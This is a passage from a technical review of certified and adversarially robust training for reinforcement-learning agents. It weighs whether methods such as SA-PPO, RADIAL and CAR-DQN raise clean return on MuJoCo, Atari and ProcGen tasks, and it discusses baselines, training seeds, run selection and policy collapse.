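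A poorly tuned baseline is also a less likely explanation for the Humanoid result. The standard agent reached only about 2,000 points with the published settings, so Zhang and colleagues searched for better settings and raised its score to about 5,000. They used the same settings for SA-PPO, apart from the robustness weight. Still, the table probably overstates the gain somewhat. The standard agent scored 5,648 ± 87 when they added random noise to its observations, but averaged only 5,271 without noise, with a spread of over 1,000. That clean average probably includes a few early falls. Measured against 5,648, the certified agent's gain is 13 percent.

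The certificate for Humanoid is loose. In the units of the SA-PPO penalty, Zhang and colleagues certify that perturbations change the policy by at most 0.12 on Hopper, 0.10 on Walker2d and 3.5 on Humanoid. The limits for standard agents are 32, 32 and 925,140. A value of 0.12 allows a combined shift of about half a standard deviation in the motor commands, while 3.5 allows about 2.7 standard deviations, enough to change the robot's behaviour considerably. Humanoid, the task with the largest gain with PPO, therefore has the weakest guarantee. Zhang and colleagues note that a higher robustness weight would tighten the certificates but also reduce performance.

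With DDPG, the certified agent gains 52 percent on Ant and 143 percent on Walker2d, loses 5 percent on Hopper and does slightly worse on Reacher. The large gains are over weak baselines. On Walker2d, for example, the standard DDPG agent earns 1,870, while standard PPO earns 4,620. Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2025) remark in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* that DDPG doesn't seem to perform adequately on the common MuJoCo tasks. The penalty may have stabilized an algorithm that was learning badly, in which case a better algorithm need not gain as much. Zhang and colleagues also trained 11 agents and reported the one with the median attacked return, so the clean returns in the table need not be typical.

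The DDPG certificates are fairly tight. Motor commands range from −1 to 1, and on Walker2d the bounds confine each of the certified agent's commands to an interval 0.05 wide on average, compared with 0.82 for the standard agent. The certified agent has a meaningful guarantee and also earns a higher clean return than the standard agent.

### What the provable bound itself costs

The two right-hand columns of the table help separate the return lost to the bound from the return lost to the penalty. Ordinary gradient search can't solve the maximization because the penalty is at its minimum of zero when ŝ = s, so its gradient there is zero. Langevin sampling adds random noise to each step to get away from that point.

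The convex-relaxation agents have higher clean returns than the Langevin agents in five of eight comparisons, lower returns in two, and equal returns in one. With PPO, they score 9 percent lower on Walker2d and 3 percent lower on Humanoid, but 5 percent higher on Hopper. With DDPG, they match or beat the Langevin agents on all five tasks. There is no sign that loose bounds consistently lower clean returns by making agents too cautious, although variation between training runs could easily hide a small reduction. The two solvers may also have ended up with different robustness weights, because Zhang and colleagues chose the weight from a list of values.

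Training on the bound seems to have reduced return more under attack. In six of the eight comparisons, the Langevin agent scored higher under the strongest of five attacks. On Humanoid, it scored 6,074 and the convex-relaxation agent scored 4,690. On RoadRunner, by contrast, SA-DQN did far better under attack when trained on bounds. This may be because a search comes close to the worst perturbation over 11 or 17 sensor readings but often misses it over 7,056 pixels.

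### The loss on HalfCheetah

Oikarinen and colleagues compared standard PPO with RADIAL-PPO and the convex-relaxation version of SA-PPO. Their ± values are standard errors over 50 episodes, so they are about a seventh of the standard deviations.

| Task | Budget in training | Standard PPO | SA-PPO | RADIAL-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 0.075 | 3,635 ± 51 | 3,776 ± 186 | 5,252 ± 10 |
| Hopper | 0.075 | 2,741 ± 126 | 3,585 ± 56 | 3,738 ± 4 |
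| HalfCheetah | 0.15 | 5,566 ± 9 | 4,175 ± 30 | 4,724 ± 11 |

RADIAL-PPO gains 44 percent in unperturbed return on Walker2d and 36 percent on Hopper. The Walker2d gain would be much smaller against Zhang and colleagues' standard agent, which scored 4,620. On HalfCheetah, SA-PPO loses 25 percent and RADIAL-PPO loses 15 percent, which is more than variation between episodes can explain.

The protection on HalfCheetah is also of little use until the perturbations are large. Oikarinen and colleagues attacked the agents with perturbations chosen to change the action as much as possible. At a perturbation size of 0.075, half that used in training, the standard agent still earned a return of 5,179, more than SA-PPO (4,179) or RADIAL-PPO (4,480). It fell behind only at the full training size of 0.15, where it earned 1,484 against about 4,000 for the other two. The standard agent would therefore have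 been the better choice for sensor errors of up to 0.075, at least under this attack.

Oikarinen and colleagues don't explain the loss, so any explanation is conjecture. The size of the problem probably isn't the cause, because HalfCheetah and Walker2d have the same numbers of sensor readings and motors. The perturbation budget is a more likely cause, because HalfCheetah's is twice the usual one for Hopper and three times the usual one for Walker2d. However, Ant has the same budget as HalfCheetah, and SA-PPO earned almost exactly as much there as standard PPO when Li and colleagues tested it in 2025.

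The effect on return may also depend on whether a fall ends the episode. It does in Hopper and Walker2d, so a steadier policy can earn more by staying upright, which could make up for a slower gait. A HalfCheetah episode always runs to its full length, so steadiness brings no such benefit. The Hopper results fit this explanation, since the certified PPO agent's return varied by only 2 points between episodes, while the standard agent's varied by 542.

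HalfCheetah might also reward a fast gait that depends on very accurate readings. The best evidence for this comes from Nakanishi and colleagues, who worked with soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that reuses old experience and learns from fewer steps than PPO. They compared standard SAC with Robust-SAC, which adds Zhang and colleagues' penalty, and with two methods of their own, VALT-EPS and VALT-SOFT, which derive an imagined adversary from the agent's value estimates. They measured robustness using attacks, not certificates.

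| Clean return | SAC | Robust-SAC | VALT-EPS | VALT-SOFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 10,985 | 6,350 | 6,027 | 5,881 |
| Hopper | 3,199 | 3,237 | 3,297 | 3,228 |
| Walker2d | 5,866 | 5,840 | 5,901 | 5,604 |
| Ant | 6,583 | 6,790 | 6,332 | 6,719 |

The robust agents lose 42 to 46 percent of return on HalfCheetah and less than 5 percent on every other task. When Nakanishi and colleagues added random noise within the budget, the standard HalfCheetah agent dropped from 10,985 to 6,411, close to what the robust agents score without noise. Its extra speed apparently depends on a level of accuracy that it loses even when the errors are random.

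That can't be the full explanation, because the same noise cut the standard Ant agent's return from 6,583 to 996, but Robust-SAC lost no unperturbed return on Ant. A robust agent has to give up return only if no error-tolerant gait is as fast as the standard agent's. Ant seems to have an error-tolerant gait that fast. HalfCheetah may lack one, or the robust agents may not have found it in their million steps.

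If the fast gait is the cause, experiments with PPO may understate the loss of return on HalfCheetah. The standard PPO agents in these papers get returns between 5,000 and 6,000 there, about the same as the robust SAC agents, so they may never have learned the gait that robustness rules out. Nakanishi and colleagues found that adding the same penalty to PPO reduced return by only 5 percent.

### Newer methods

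CAR-PPO, from Li and colleagues (2025), is the counterpart of CAR-DQN for continuous actions. For each sampled state, it uses PGD or Langevin sampling to search for the perturbation that most worsens PPO's objective, which gives no provable bound. Like CAR-DQN, it weights the states by their loss. Li and colleagues test the agents with six attacks instead of certificates. Because results vary between training runs, they train 17 agents and report the median.

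| Clean return | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PPO | 3,081 | 4,622 | 5,048 | 5,381 |
| SA-PPO | 3,518 | 4,875 | 4,780 | 5,367 |
| RADIAL-PPO | 3,254 | 2,531 | 4,739 | 4,358 |
| WocaR-PPO | 3,629 | 4,226 | 4,723 | 4,069 |
| CAR-PPO, Langevin | 3,566 | 4,622 | 4,599 | 5,056 |
| CAR-PPO, PGD | 3,711 | 4,755 | 5,053 | 5,029 |

CAR-PPO with PGD matches or beats standard PPO's return on three tasks and falls 7 percent short on Ant. RADIAL-PPO and WocaR-PPO, which both use provable bounds, beat standard PPO on Hopper but fall short on the other three tasks. RADIAL-PPO's return on Walker2d is 45 percent below standard PPO's, the opposite of what Oikarinen and colleagues reported for their own method.

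The bounds may not explain the lower returns in the table, because the methods also have different objectives and CAR-PPO is sensitive to its settings. Li and colleagues tried three values of the coefficient that controls how strongly CAR-PPO concentrates on the worst states. With PGD on HalfCheetah, clean return was 4,751 at the lowest value, 3,291 at the middle one and 5,053 at the highest. Using the middle value would have changed the result from no loss in return to a 35 percent loss. Since the returns don't rise or fall steadily with the coefficient, some of the difference is probably due to chance in training.

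Two papers from September 2026 use provable bounds differently. Li and colleagues at the University of Houston, who are not the group that developed CAR-PPO, certify lower bounds on return-based utility for policies smoothed with random noise. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, by Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, uses convex relaxation during training but evaluates the trained agents only by attacking them.

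Advis computes worst-case action probabilities as RADIAL-PPO does. It then estimates the return under attack by reweighting episodes the agent has already played, giving more weight to those whose actions the worst-case policy would have been more likely to take. Unlike SA-PPO and RADIAL-PPO, it accounts for the accumulated effect of perturbations by multiplying these weights over successive steps. The table gives clean return, followed by the lowest return under three types of learned attack.

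| Clean / attacked return | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA-PPO penalty | 4,903 / 3,796 | 3,555 / 1,129 | 6,129 / 401 |
| RADIAL-PPO | 4,054 / 4,028 | 3,487 / 859 | 3,114 / 543 |
| WocaR-PPO | 5,666 / −89 | 3,317 / 596 | 6,403 / 185 |
| Advis | 4,781 / 4,111 | 2,600 / 1,569 | 4,627 / 2,155 |

Andam and colleagues don't list a standard PPO agent alongside these methods, so the table can't show how much any method reduces clean return. A baseline from the older papers wouldn't be a fair comparison because this paper uses a newer version of the simulated tasks.

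The table shows a trade-off between clean and attacked return among the robust methods. Advis has the highest attacked return on all three tasks but the lowest clean return on Hopper, 27 percent below that of the SA-PPO penalty. WocaR-PPO has the highest clean return on HalfCheetah and Walker2d and the lowest attacked return on both. Its attacked return may be low partly because Andam and colleagues ran each method without the SA-PPO penalty that earlier versions of WocaR-PPO include. An agent can therefore train on provable bounds and keep a high clean return without gaining much robustness.

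## Are the reported gains in clean return real?

Some of the reported gains are probably real, but fewer than appear in the results tables. The gain on Humanoid has the best support because it appeared across at least 15 training runs and remained after Zhang and colleagues found better settings for the standard agent. Many other gains come from comparisons in which the certified agent trained for longer or the standard agent did unusually badly. When researchers repeated the PPO comparisons with 15 or more training runs per method, some gains shrank and others became large losses.

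### How robust training could raise clean return

The usual explanation for these gains is that a robustness term also acts as a regularizer, an addition to training that discourages needlessly complicated solutions. An agent learns from a limited sample of states, and between those states its network may react sharply to details irrelevant to the task. The robustness term penalizes such reactions, so what the agent learns in one state carries over to similar ones. This should help when the best action changes little between neighbouring states.

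Shen and colleagues made that case in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Smooth Policy* (2020). Zhang and colleagues describe it as concurrent work with a penalty similar to theirs, although it aimed to improve generalization, not robustness.

The explanation works best for Humanoid, which has 376 sensor readings. Standard PPO did well there only after Zhang and colleagues changed its learning rates, while SA-PPO earned similarly high returns with both the old and new rates. The penalty apparently made training less sensitive to the learning rate, as one might expect of a regularizer. The agent trained with Langevin sampling, which gives no provable bound, gained slightly more than the certified agent, so the bound wasn't essential to the gain.

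A different way of smoothing the policy also helped on Humanoid. In *Breaking the Barrier*, Sun, Gao and Weng (2024) trained PPO agents that act on the median of many noisy copies of each observation. Such an agent earned a return of 6,956, compared with 4,913 for a standard one.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that robust training helps most when there are many sensor readings, since SA-DDPG also gained on Ant and Walker2d. Other results don't fit this well. Certified agents lose return on HalfCheetah, which has as many readings as Walker2d, and robust versions of PPO and SAC earn only about as much as the standard versions on Ant.

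Another possible explanation for the gains in DQN is that robust training makes Q-values more accurate. Li and colleagues argue that ordinary training controls only the average error of the Q-values, while CAR-DQN targets the largest error. They construct a task in which a network with a tiny average error has a harmful perturbation near almost every state. But without perturbations, the network chooses a wrong action in only a tiny share of states. The example therefore explains why a standard agent can be fragile, but gives little reason to expect that fixing the fragility would raise clean return.

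One of their experiments also suggests that concentrating on large errors isn't enough. They trained a DQN without perturbations on the squared error, which gives large errors more weight. The agent scored 21.8 in Freeway and 30,620 in RoadRunner, far below the 33.9 and 43,795 of an agent trained on the ordinary loss.

Robust training can also make Q-values less accurate. Oikarinen and colleagues compared predicted Q-values with the rewards that followed in an episode of Freeway, and found that SA-DQN consistently overestimated those rewards. Freeway is also the game in which SA-DQN loses the largest share of its clean return.

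### Extra training steps

RADIAL-DQN and CAR-DQN both start from a standard agent trained for 6 million steps, then train for another 4.5 million. The results tables compare them with that starting agent. They have had 75 percent more training than the baseline, so any gain in clean return could come from the additional steps.

The standard agent probably had room to improve. Zhang and colleagues, who trained and released it, note that their clean scores may be lower than those in most DQN papers, which train for 20 million frames. They also had to reduce the learning rate in BankHeist to 0.00001 because training didn't converge reliably within 6 million steps. Li and colleagues used a rate 12.5 times as high, 0.000125, for the version of CAR-DQN trained on bounds. A second phase of training at this higher rate could have produced its 2.5 percent gain in BankHeist even without a robust loss.

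The obvious check is to give a standard agent another 4.5 million steps of ordinary training. Li and colleagues may have done this in an experiment where they report training agents with three different measures of the Q-value error. One measure, the 1-norm, is the average absolute error, which corresponds to ordinary DQN training. If the 1-norm agent had the same extra steps as CAR-DQN, it can serve as the control, and CAR-DQN would still gain 2 percent over it in BankHeist (1,356.0 against 1,325.5) and 13 percent in RoadRunner (49,500 against 43,795).

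The BankHeist score casts doubt on this reading. Oikarinen and colleagues had earlier published a clean score of 1,325.5 for the released standard agent, with a standard error of 5.7, and the 1-norm agent has exactly the same score and standard error. Two networks with different training would be unlikely to match on both numbers, so the 1-norm agent may be the released agent without any extra training, at least in this game. The RoadRunner scores do differ (43,795 and 43,390), but by no more than one would expect from testing a single network twice. It therefore remains unclear whether anyone has run the control.

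SA-DQN provides a fairer test because Zhang and colleagues trained it for 6 million steps, the same as the standard agent. The first 1.5 million steps used no robustness term, the next 4 million raised the perturbation budget gradually, and the last 500,000 used the full budget. Zhang's team found that SA-DQN's clean return was 12 percent lower than the standard agent's in Freeway and 6 percent lower in BankHeist, and it wasn't higher in any game.

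Even this comparison isn't fully matched. In RoadRunner, Zhang and colleagues updated the target network, a slower-changing copy of the Q-network used in DQN training, every 32,000 steps for SA-DQN and every 2,000 for the standard agent. They used the slower schedule because it helped SA-DQN converge.

Another problem with the 12 percent gain that Li and colleagues measured for SA-DQN in RoadRunner is that their papers imply different amounts of training for the agent. According to their 2024 paper, every robust agent was trained for 4.5 million steps on top of the standard agent's 6 million. Their 2025 paper repeats the scores but describes the SA-DQN agent as the one Zhang and colleagues released.

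Training for more steps doesn't guarantee a higher clean return. Oikarinen et al. trained a standard A3C agent for 20 million steps, then continued with their robust loss for another 10 million, and its clean score in BankHeist still fell by 6.5 percent. Extra steps also can't explain the gains on simulated robots, where Zhang et al. and Oikarinen et al. each trained their standard and robust agents for the same number of steps.

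### Weak and strong baselines

A reported gain also depends on how well the standard agent did. In RoadRunner, the standard DQN's score varies by about 4,000 points between other papers, and Sun and colleagues report a higher score than any of them, 48,320. That is above every published score for SA-DQN or RADIAL-DQN in this game.

Whether RADIAL-DQN and SA-DQN gain or lose return in RoadRunner depends on whose measurements are used. In Li and colleagues' results, RADIAL-DQN scores 11 percent higher than the standard agent and SA-DQN 12 percent higher. In Sun and colleagues' results, RADIAL-DQN scores 18 percent lower and SA-DQN 3 percent lower. Sun and colleagues appear to have averaged only five episodes, so the standard agent's score has a standard error of about 2,700 points. That is too imprecise to establish a loss, but it also shows that a gain of about 10 percent in this game is little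 evidence of a real improvement.

Tuning the standard agent can have a much larger effect. On Humanoid, the certified agent's return of 6,401 is about 220 percent higher than the standard agent's return with its published settings, but 21 percent higher after Zhang and colleagues changed the standard agent's learning rates. Few researchers report a similar search for their other baselines, so some of the remaining gains might also shrink with tuning.

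On Walker2d, the baseline agent that trained longer earned less. Zhang and colleagues' standard PPO agent earned 4,620 after about 2 million steps. Oikarinen and colleagues' standard agent, trained with the same code for about 4.1 million steps, earned only 3,635. RADIAL-PPO earned 44 percent more than the weaker baseline but only 14 percent more than the stronger one. Longer training can sometimes make a PPO agent worse, but chance is at least as likely an explanation.

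### Variation between training runs

Training begins with random network weights, and the agent explores by taking partly random actions. A number called the seed determines this randomness. Two runs of the same program with different seeds can produce robots that walk in different ways and earn very different returns. The ± values in most of the results tables describe how one trained agent's return varies between episodes, so they don't include the variation between seeds.

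Comparing a single training run of each method can suggest a large gain where none exists. Suppose that standard and certified training are equally good on some task, and that runs of either method earn 4,000 points on average, with a standard deviation of 800 between runs. A researcher trains one agent with each method and tests both over so many episodes that their scores are almost exact. The difference between the two scores still has a standard deviation of √2 × 800 ≈ 1,130 points. In about 24 percent of such experiments, the certified agent will beat the standard one by at least 800 points, or 20 percent of the average return, and in another 24 percent it will lose by at least that much.

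If the researcher instead trains 15 agents with each method and compares the averages, the standard deviation of the difference falls to 800 × √(2/15) ≈ 290 points, and a gap of 800 points or more would occur by chance less than 1 percent of the time.

Tuning can create an apparent gain from the same randomness. If a researcher trains one agent with each of six robustness weights and reports the one with the highest clean return, that agent will earn about 5,010 points on average even if the weight has no effect. That is 25 percent more than a single standard run. Zhang and colleagues chose the weight for SA-PPO from six values, but this would inflate the reported clean return only if clean return influenced their choice.

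Sun and colleagues provide some of the strongest evidence against a general gain. They trained each kind of PPO agent 15 times on Walker2d and Hopper, reported a median agent for each, then rescaled the returns and averaged them over the two tasks. Their figures match a scale on which 1 is the highest return they report for each task, with or without an attack. On this scale, the clean return was 0.870 for standard PPO, compared with 0.895 for WocaR-PPO (3 percent higher), 0.800 for SA-PPO (8 percent lower) and 0.658 for RADIAL-PPO (24 percent lower).

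The results behind these averages differ greatly between tasks. The next table gives the standard agent's clean return in points and how much the other agents' returns differ from it. It also includes results from Li and colleagues (2025), who reported medians of 17 runs.

| Task | Agent | Oikarinen and colleagues | Li and colleagues (2025) | Sun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | Standard PPO | 3,635 | 4,622 | 4,301 |
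| | SA-PPO | +4% | +5% | +1% |
| | RADIAL-PPO | +44% | −45% | −48% |
| | WocaR-PPO | | −9% | −4% |
| Hopper | Standard PPO | 2,741 | 3,081 | 3,321 |
| | SA-PPO | +31% | +14% | −17% |
| | RADIAL-PPO | +36% | +6% | −1% |
| | WocaR-PPO | | +18% | +10% |

RADIAL-PPO's gain on Walker2d becomes a loss of nearly half in both of the comparisons with many runs. It seems less likely here that researchers took less care with a rival's method than with their own, because Tsui-Wei Weng co-wrote both the original RADIAL paper and *Breaking the Barrier*. Training time may explain part of the reversal. Sun and colleagues trained their own agents for 2 million steps, about half as many as Oikarinen and colleagues used, and RADIAL-PPO may need longer to learn a good gait.

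On Hopper, the gains for SA-PPO and RADIAL-PPO shrink from one column to the next as the standard agent's return rises. Between the first column and the last, RADIAL-PPO's return falls by about 450 points while the standard agent's rises by about 580, so the weak baseline in the first column accounts for more than half of the gain that disappears.

Results from a single agent can be unreliable. On Hopper, two SA-PPO agents that used Langevin sampling had opposite results: Zhang and colleagues' agent gained 11 percent, while Sun and colleagues' lost 17 percent. The latter has no certificate, so its loss isn't direct evidence about certified training.

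WocaR-PPO, which uses provable bounds, is the exception. On Hopper, it gained 10 percent in one of the two comparisons with many runs and 18 percent in the other. This and the gain on Humanoid are the most credible gains for a certified method. The Hopper gain also fits the idea that a steadier policy earns more in tasks where a fall ends the episode, although WocaR-PPO lost some return on Walker2d, where a fall also ends the episode.

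### Choosing which run to report

A median protects against reporting an unusually lucky or unlucky run, but the effect on clean return depends on what the researchers took the median of. Sun and colleagues chose their median agents by considering clean return together with the returns under two types of attack. Zhang and colleagues chose their DDPG agents by attacked return alone, which can distort the clean return, as in this invented example:

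| Run | Clean return | Attacked return |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5,000 | 600 |
| B | 4,400 | 1,500 |
| C | 3,000 | 1,000 |

The median clean return is 4,400, from run B. The median attacked return is 1,000, from run C, so a researcher who picks the run with the median attacked return will report a clean return of 3,000, which is 32 percent below the median. The error could equally well overstate clean return, and it could affect the standard agent, the certified agent or both.

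Medians also hide failures. With 15 runs, the seven worst agents could earn nothing without changing the median, so a method that often fails to learn could look as good as a reliable one.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021), Agarwal and colleagues recommend reporting the uncertainty that comes from having only a few runs. They suggest using the interquartile mean, among other measures, which averages the scores that remain after dropping the lowest and highest quarters. It uses more of the data than a median and is less sensitive to extreme runs than an ordinary mean. A researcher can estimate its uncertainty by drawing many random samples from the completed runs, with repeats allowed, and recalculating it each time. If the resulting range for the difference between two methods includes zero, the runs don't establish a gain or a loss.

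A sound comparison for certified training also has to match the total number of training steps, including any ordinary training before the robust phase. The standard agent should get as many tuning trials as the certified one, and researchers should decide how to select agents before they see the clean returns. In the Humanoid experiment, which comes closest to meeting these conditions, Zhang and colleagues gave both methods the same number of steps, tuned the standard agent's learning rates, and showed the quartiles of at least 15 runs instead of a single agent.

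### New levels

If robust training works as a regularizer, its benefits should be clearest in situations the agent hasn't seen before. Oikarinen and colleagues tested this with ProcGen, a set of games with randomly generated levels. They trained standard PPO and RADIAL-PPO for 25 million steps each on 200 levels of Fruitbot, CoinRun and Jumper, then tested both on the full range of levels. The table gives average clean scores over 1,000 episodes.

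| Game | Levels | Standard PPO | RADIAL-PPO | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruitbot | Training | 30.20 | 28.03 | −7% |
| | Full range | 26.09 | 26.08 | 0% |
| CoinRun | Training | 8.31 | 7.12 | −14% |
| | Full range | 6.65 | 6.66 | 0% |
| Jumper | Training | 8.69 | 6.59 | −24% |
| | Full range | 4.22 | 3.85 | −9% |

Reaching the coin in CoinRun is worth 10 points, so the scores correspond to success rates of 83 percent for the standard agent and 71 percent for RADIAL-PPO on the training levels. On the full range of levels, both agents succeeded about two-thirds of the time. The standard agent's advantage in CoinRun and Fruitbot was therefore limited to its training levels. The 9 percent loss in Jumper is about 1.7 times its standard error, so it could be due to chance.

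RADIAL-PPO narrowed the gap between scores on training levels and new ones mainly by lowering the scores on the training levels. A useful regularizer should raise scores on new levels, and RADIAL-PPO didn't do so in any of the three games. The narrower gap therefore doesn't show that robust training merely removes overfitting, meaning skill that works only on the training levels.

The apparent tie on new levels also depends on how the agents choose their actions. In the table, each agent always takes its policy's most probable action. Oikarinen and colleagues also ran the same agents with actions sampled from the policy's probabilities, as PPO agents do during training. The standard agent's score on the full range of CoinRun levels then rose from 6.65 to 7.99, while RADIAL-PPO's rose only to 7.14. With sampling, RADIAL-PPO scored 11 percent lower than the standard agent in CoinRun and 10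 percent lower in Fruitbot. Both gaps are well beyond what variation between episodes would produce, so the loss did carry over to new levels in these two games.

In Fruitbot experiments that varied the number of training levels, RADIAL-PPO was competitive with standard PPO on new levels in most cases, but it struggled when there were only 10 training levels. This is the opposite of what the regularization explanation predicts, because a regularizer should help most when there are few levels and overfitting is at its worst.

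### Altered images

Agents can also be tested under natural changes to the image, such as different brightness and contrast. When Korkmaz did this with Atari agents in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (2023), standard agents withstood the changes better than robustly trained ones. According to Li and colleagues' summary of the work, even SA-DQN and RADIAL-DQN agents are vulnerable to some changes that don't depend on the particular policy.

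This result is consistent with the certificates, which at the usual budget cover changes of at most 1/255 per pixel. Making the whole screen brighter by 10/255 is ten times that. The result is evidence against the idea that training on tiny perturbations makes an Atari agent generally better at interpreting the screen. If that were the source of the gains in clean return, the same agents should also cope better with a slightly brighter picture, but they coped worse.

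## When does certified training stop an agent from learning or exploring?

Certified training can fail if the robustness term overwhelms the ordinary loss. The agent may then act nearly the same way whatever is on the screen, or earn no reward, and still have a perfect certificate. The published failures mostly involve loose bounds or an overly strict robustness term. It is harder to say whether certified training also makes agents explore less, because researchers usually report final scores rather than the states their agents visited.

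### How a policy can stop reacting

Once a policy takes the same action whatever it observes, the robustness term does not push training away from that policy. The ordinary loss does, but only if the agent's experience includes states where another action is better.

In a DQN, this can start a feedback loop:

1. The robustness term makes the network less sensitive to the image, and the network prefers the same action in more and more states.
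2. The agent visits a narrower range of states.
3. The replay buffer, a store of recent steps that the network trains on, fills with similar experience. It commonly holds 200,000 steps, so in a run of 4.5 million steps the agent overwrites everything it started with before the run is 5 percent complete.
4. Q-values for neglected actions and states stay wrong because no data contradict them. The prediction error on the stored steps can be small even if the policy is poor.
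5. The ordinary loss now offers little resistance to the robustness term, and the network becomes less sensitive still.

A DQN also takes some actions at random, but these rarely make up for a policy that has stopped reacting. Oikarinen and colleagues let the share of random actions fall to 5 percent in most games. Suppose an agent in BankHeist, which has 18 actions, can reach a new part of the maze only by taking five particular actions in a row. If the network already ranks the right action highest at four of the five steps, only the fifth has to come up at random, and the agent succeeds about once in 440 attempts. If it ranks a wrong action highest at every step, all five have to come up at random, and the chance falls to about 1 in 6 trillion.

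### Loose bounds and oversized margins

Loose bounds can push a network toward this kind of policy early in training. With common random starting weights, interval bound propagation makes the intervals about 4 times wider in the first layer of the usual Atari network and 11 to 28 times wider in each of the next four, while each ReLU layer removes about half the width. By this rough calculation, a perturbation budget of 1/255 gives every Q-value an interval of about ±40 before training, while Q-values in Freeway are only about 1 or 2. The penalty would far exceed the ordinary loss, and the quickest way to reduce the penalty is to shrink the weights, including those that carry useful information.

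SA-DQN's fixed margin can interfere with learning even if the bounds are tight. Oikarinen and colleagues give the margin as 1. If the chicken in Freeway scores every 60 steps and the discount factor is 0.99, its discounted return is between 1.2 and 2.2, depending on how soon the next point comes. Standing still for one step delays every later point by one step, which reduces that return by 1 percent, or about 0.01 to 0.02. SA-DQN's margin requires a gap between the values of the two actions that is at least 45 times as large.

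The network has to raise the higher Q-value, lower the other, or do both to create this gap. A raised Q-value also affects later training targets, because each target includes the discounted value of the next state. If the robustness term keeps the best action's Q-value just 0.01 above its target in every state, the error builds up to 0.01/(1 − 0.99) = 1. This could explain why SA-DQN overestimated its rewards in Freeway, although Oikarinen and colleagues plotted only one episode.

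Overestimating Q-values does no harm if they all rise equally, because the ranking of actions stays the same. The danger is greater when the network prefers the wrong action, because the ordinary loss then has to close a gap between Q-values that the robustness term maintains.

RADIAL-DQN's usual penalty ignores any action with a higher Q-value than the one the agent took. When Oikarinen and colleagues tried a symmetric version that enforces the margin between Q-values in both directions, the unperturbed score fell from 44,495 to 34,905 in RoadRunner and from 1,349.5 to 1,325 in BankHeist. They suspect that stricter enforcement makes wrong Q-values harder to correct.

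### Atari agents that collapsed

The clearest failures appeared when Oikarinen and colleagues changed one part of a method. The last column gives the clean return of the unmodified RADIAL-DQN or SA-DQN.

| Change to the method | Game | Clean return | Attacked return, 5/255 | Usual clean return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RADIAL-DQN, margin coefficient 0.75 | BankHeist | 896 | 896 | 1,349.5 |
| | RoadRunner | 4,870 | 4,870 | 44,495 |
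| RADIAL-DQN, alternative loss | Freeway | 21.75 | 21.75 | 33.2 |
| | Pong | 9.9 | 1.1 | 21.0 |
| SA-DQN, IBP alone | BankHeist | 0 | 0 | 1,237.6 |

The margin coefficient sets how much of the gap between two Q-values must remain after allowing for perturbations. At the usual 0.5, the half-widths of the two intervals can together take up half the gap before the penalty starts. At 0.75 they can take up only a quarter, and at 1 the intervals would need zero width to avoid the penalty. Oikarinen and colleagues think 0.75 is too strict, so the policy collapses to a simple one with a lower reward.

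A looser margin doesn't always preserve the clean score. With a coefficient of 0.25, the agent kept a clean score of 1,347.5 in BankHeist but earned only 20,385 in RoadRunner, less than half the usual score. Oikarinen and colleagues don't report repeated training runs for this test, so chance may explain part of the difference.

With a coefficient of 0.75, the scores were identical at every attack size tested. Identical scores are expected from a policy that ignores the screen, but a good policy can also produce them. For example, the usual RADIAL-DQN agent scored 1,349.5 in BankHeist both without an attack and under an attack of size 1/255.

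The attack may also have missed perturbations that would have worked. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Bootstrapped Opportunistic Curriculum* (Wu and Vorobeychik, 2022) describes a Pong agent that kept its perfect score of 21 against a 30-step PGD attack at 20/255. The agent lost almost every point to a simpler attack that tried 1,000 random starting points. The network's gradients were nearly zero almost everywhere, so PGD had no direction to follow.

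The BankHeist agent still scored 896 points, two-thirds of the usual score, so it probably kept a useful route through the maze. The RoadRunner agent lost 89 percent of its score, which is much closer to a complete collapse.

SA-DQN never scored when trained with IBP but earned 1,237.6 with a tighter relaxation, so looser bounds can determine whether an agent learns to score at all. However, loose bounds don't cause collapse on their own. RADIAL-DQN used the same loose IBP bounds and did better than either version of SA-DQN, and in RoadRunner, switching it to tighter bounds lowered its clean score from 44,495 to 35,240. SA-DQN may collapse because it combines loose bounds with a fixed margin, which requires the network to keep every interval narrow even where two actions are almost equally good. In Pong, IBP didn't hurt SA-DQN's clean score, which stayed at 21.

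### The same score in Freeway

The alternative RADIAL loss is a strict upper bound on the ordinary loss under perturbation. It adds the worst squared prediction error for the action taken to the squared distance that the Q-value of each remaining action could move. Unlike the usual penalty, it penalizes movement that couldn't change the agent's choice. In Freeway, the resulting agent had certificates for all its actions but made 21.75 crossings, compared with 33.9 for the standard agent.

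A policy that always moves up might earn about that much. The chicken would run into cars and lose ground, but it would keep crossing, and no perturbation could change its action. The DQN that Li and colleagues trained on squared error scored nearly the same, as did a standard DQN that Fischer, Stalder and colleagues attacked while it was learning, in *Online Robustness Training for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019).

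| Freeway agent | Clean return | Attacked return | Actions certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative RADIAL loss | 21.75 | 21.75 | 100% |
| DQN trained on squared error | 21.8 | 21.7 | 0% |
| DQN attacked during training | 21.73 | 22.53 | not reported |

A good agent makes the same number of crossings when an attack overwhelms it. Wu and Vorobeychik used a single-step attack with budgets from 10/255 to 20/255 on the released SA-DQN and RADIAL-DQN agents. Both then made between 21 and 22 crossings, down from 30 and 33.

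These agents all have the same score, so they probably learned the same strategy. That they always move up is still an inference, because none of these papers reports the score for that policy. Running it for 20 episodes would settle the question.

The evidence for a constant policy is firmer in CoinRun, one of the ProcGen games. Wu and Vorobeychik left the game out of their experiments because they could match RADIAL-PPO's reward with a single fixed action, whatever the perturbation budget. RADIAL-PPO's scores also barely changed under attack. With sampled actions on the training levels, it scored 7.98 without an attack and 7.94 at 5/255, while the standard agent fell from 9.27 to 6.40. RADIAL-PPO may have learned more than a fixed action, but its CoinRun scores aren't evidence that it did.

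### Attacking the agent while it learns

The most severe collapses happened in training that used no provable bounds. Zhang and colleagues trained PPO agents that acted on attacked observations in half or all of their training steps. The table gives the agents' clean returns after training.

| Task | No attacks in training | Half of steps attacked | All steps attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,168 | 174 | 6 |
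| Walker2d | 4,620 | −11 | −113 |
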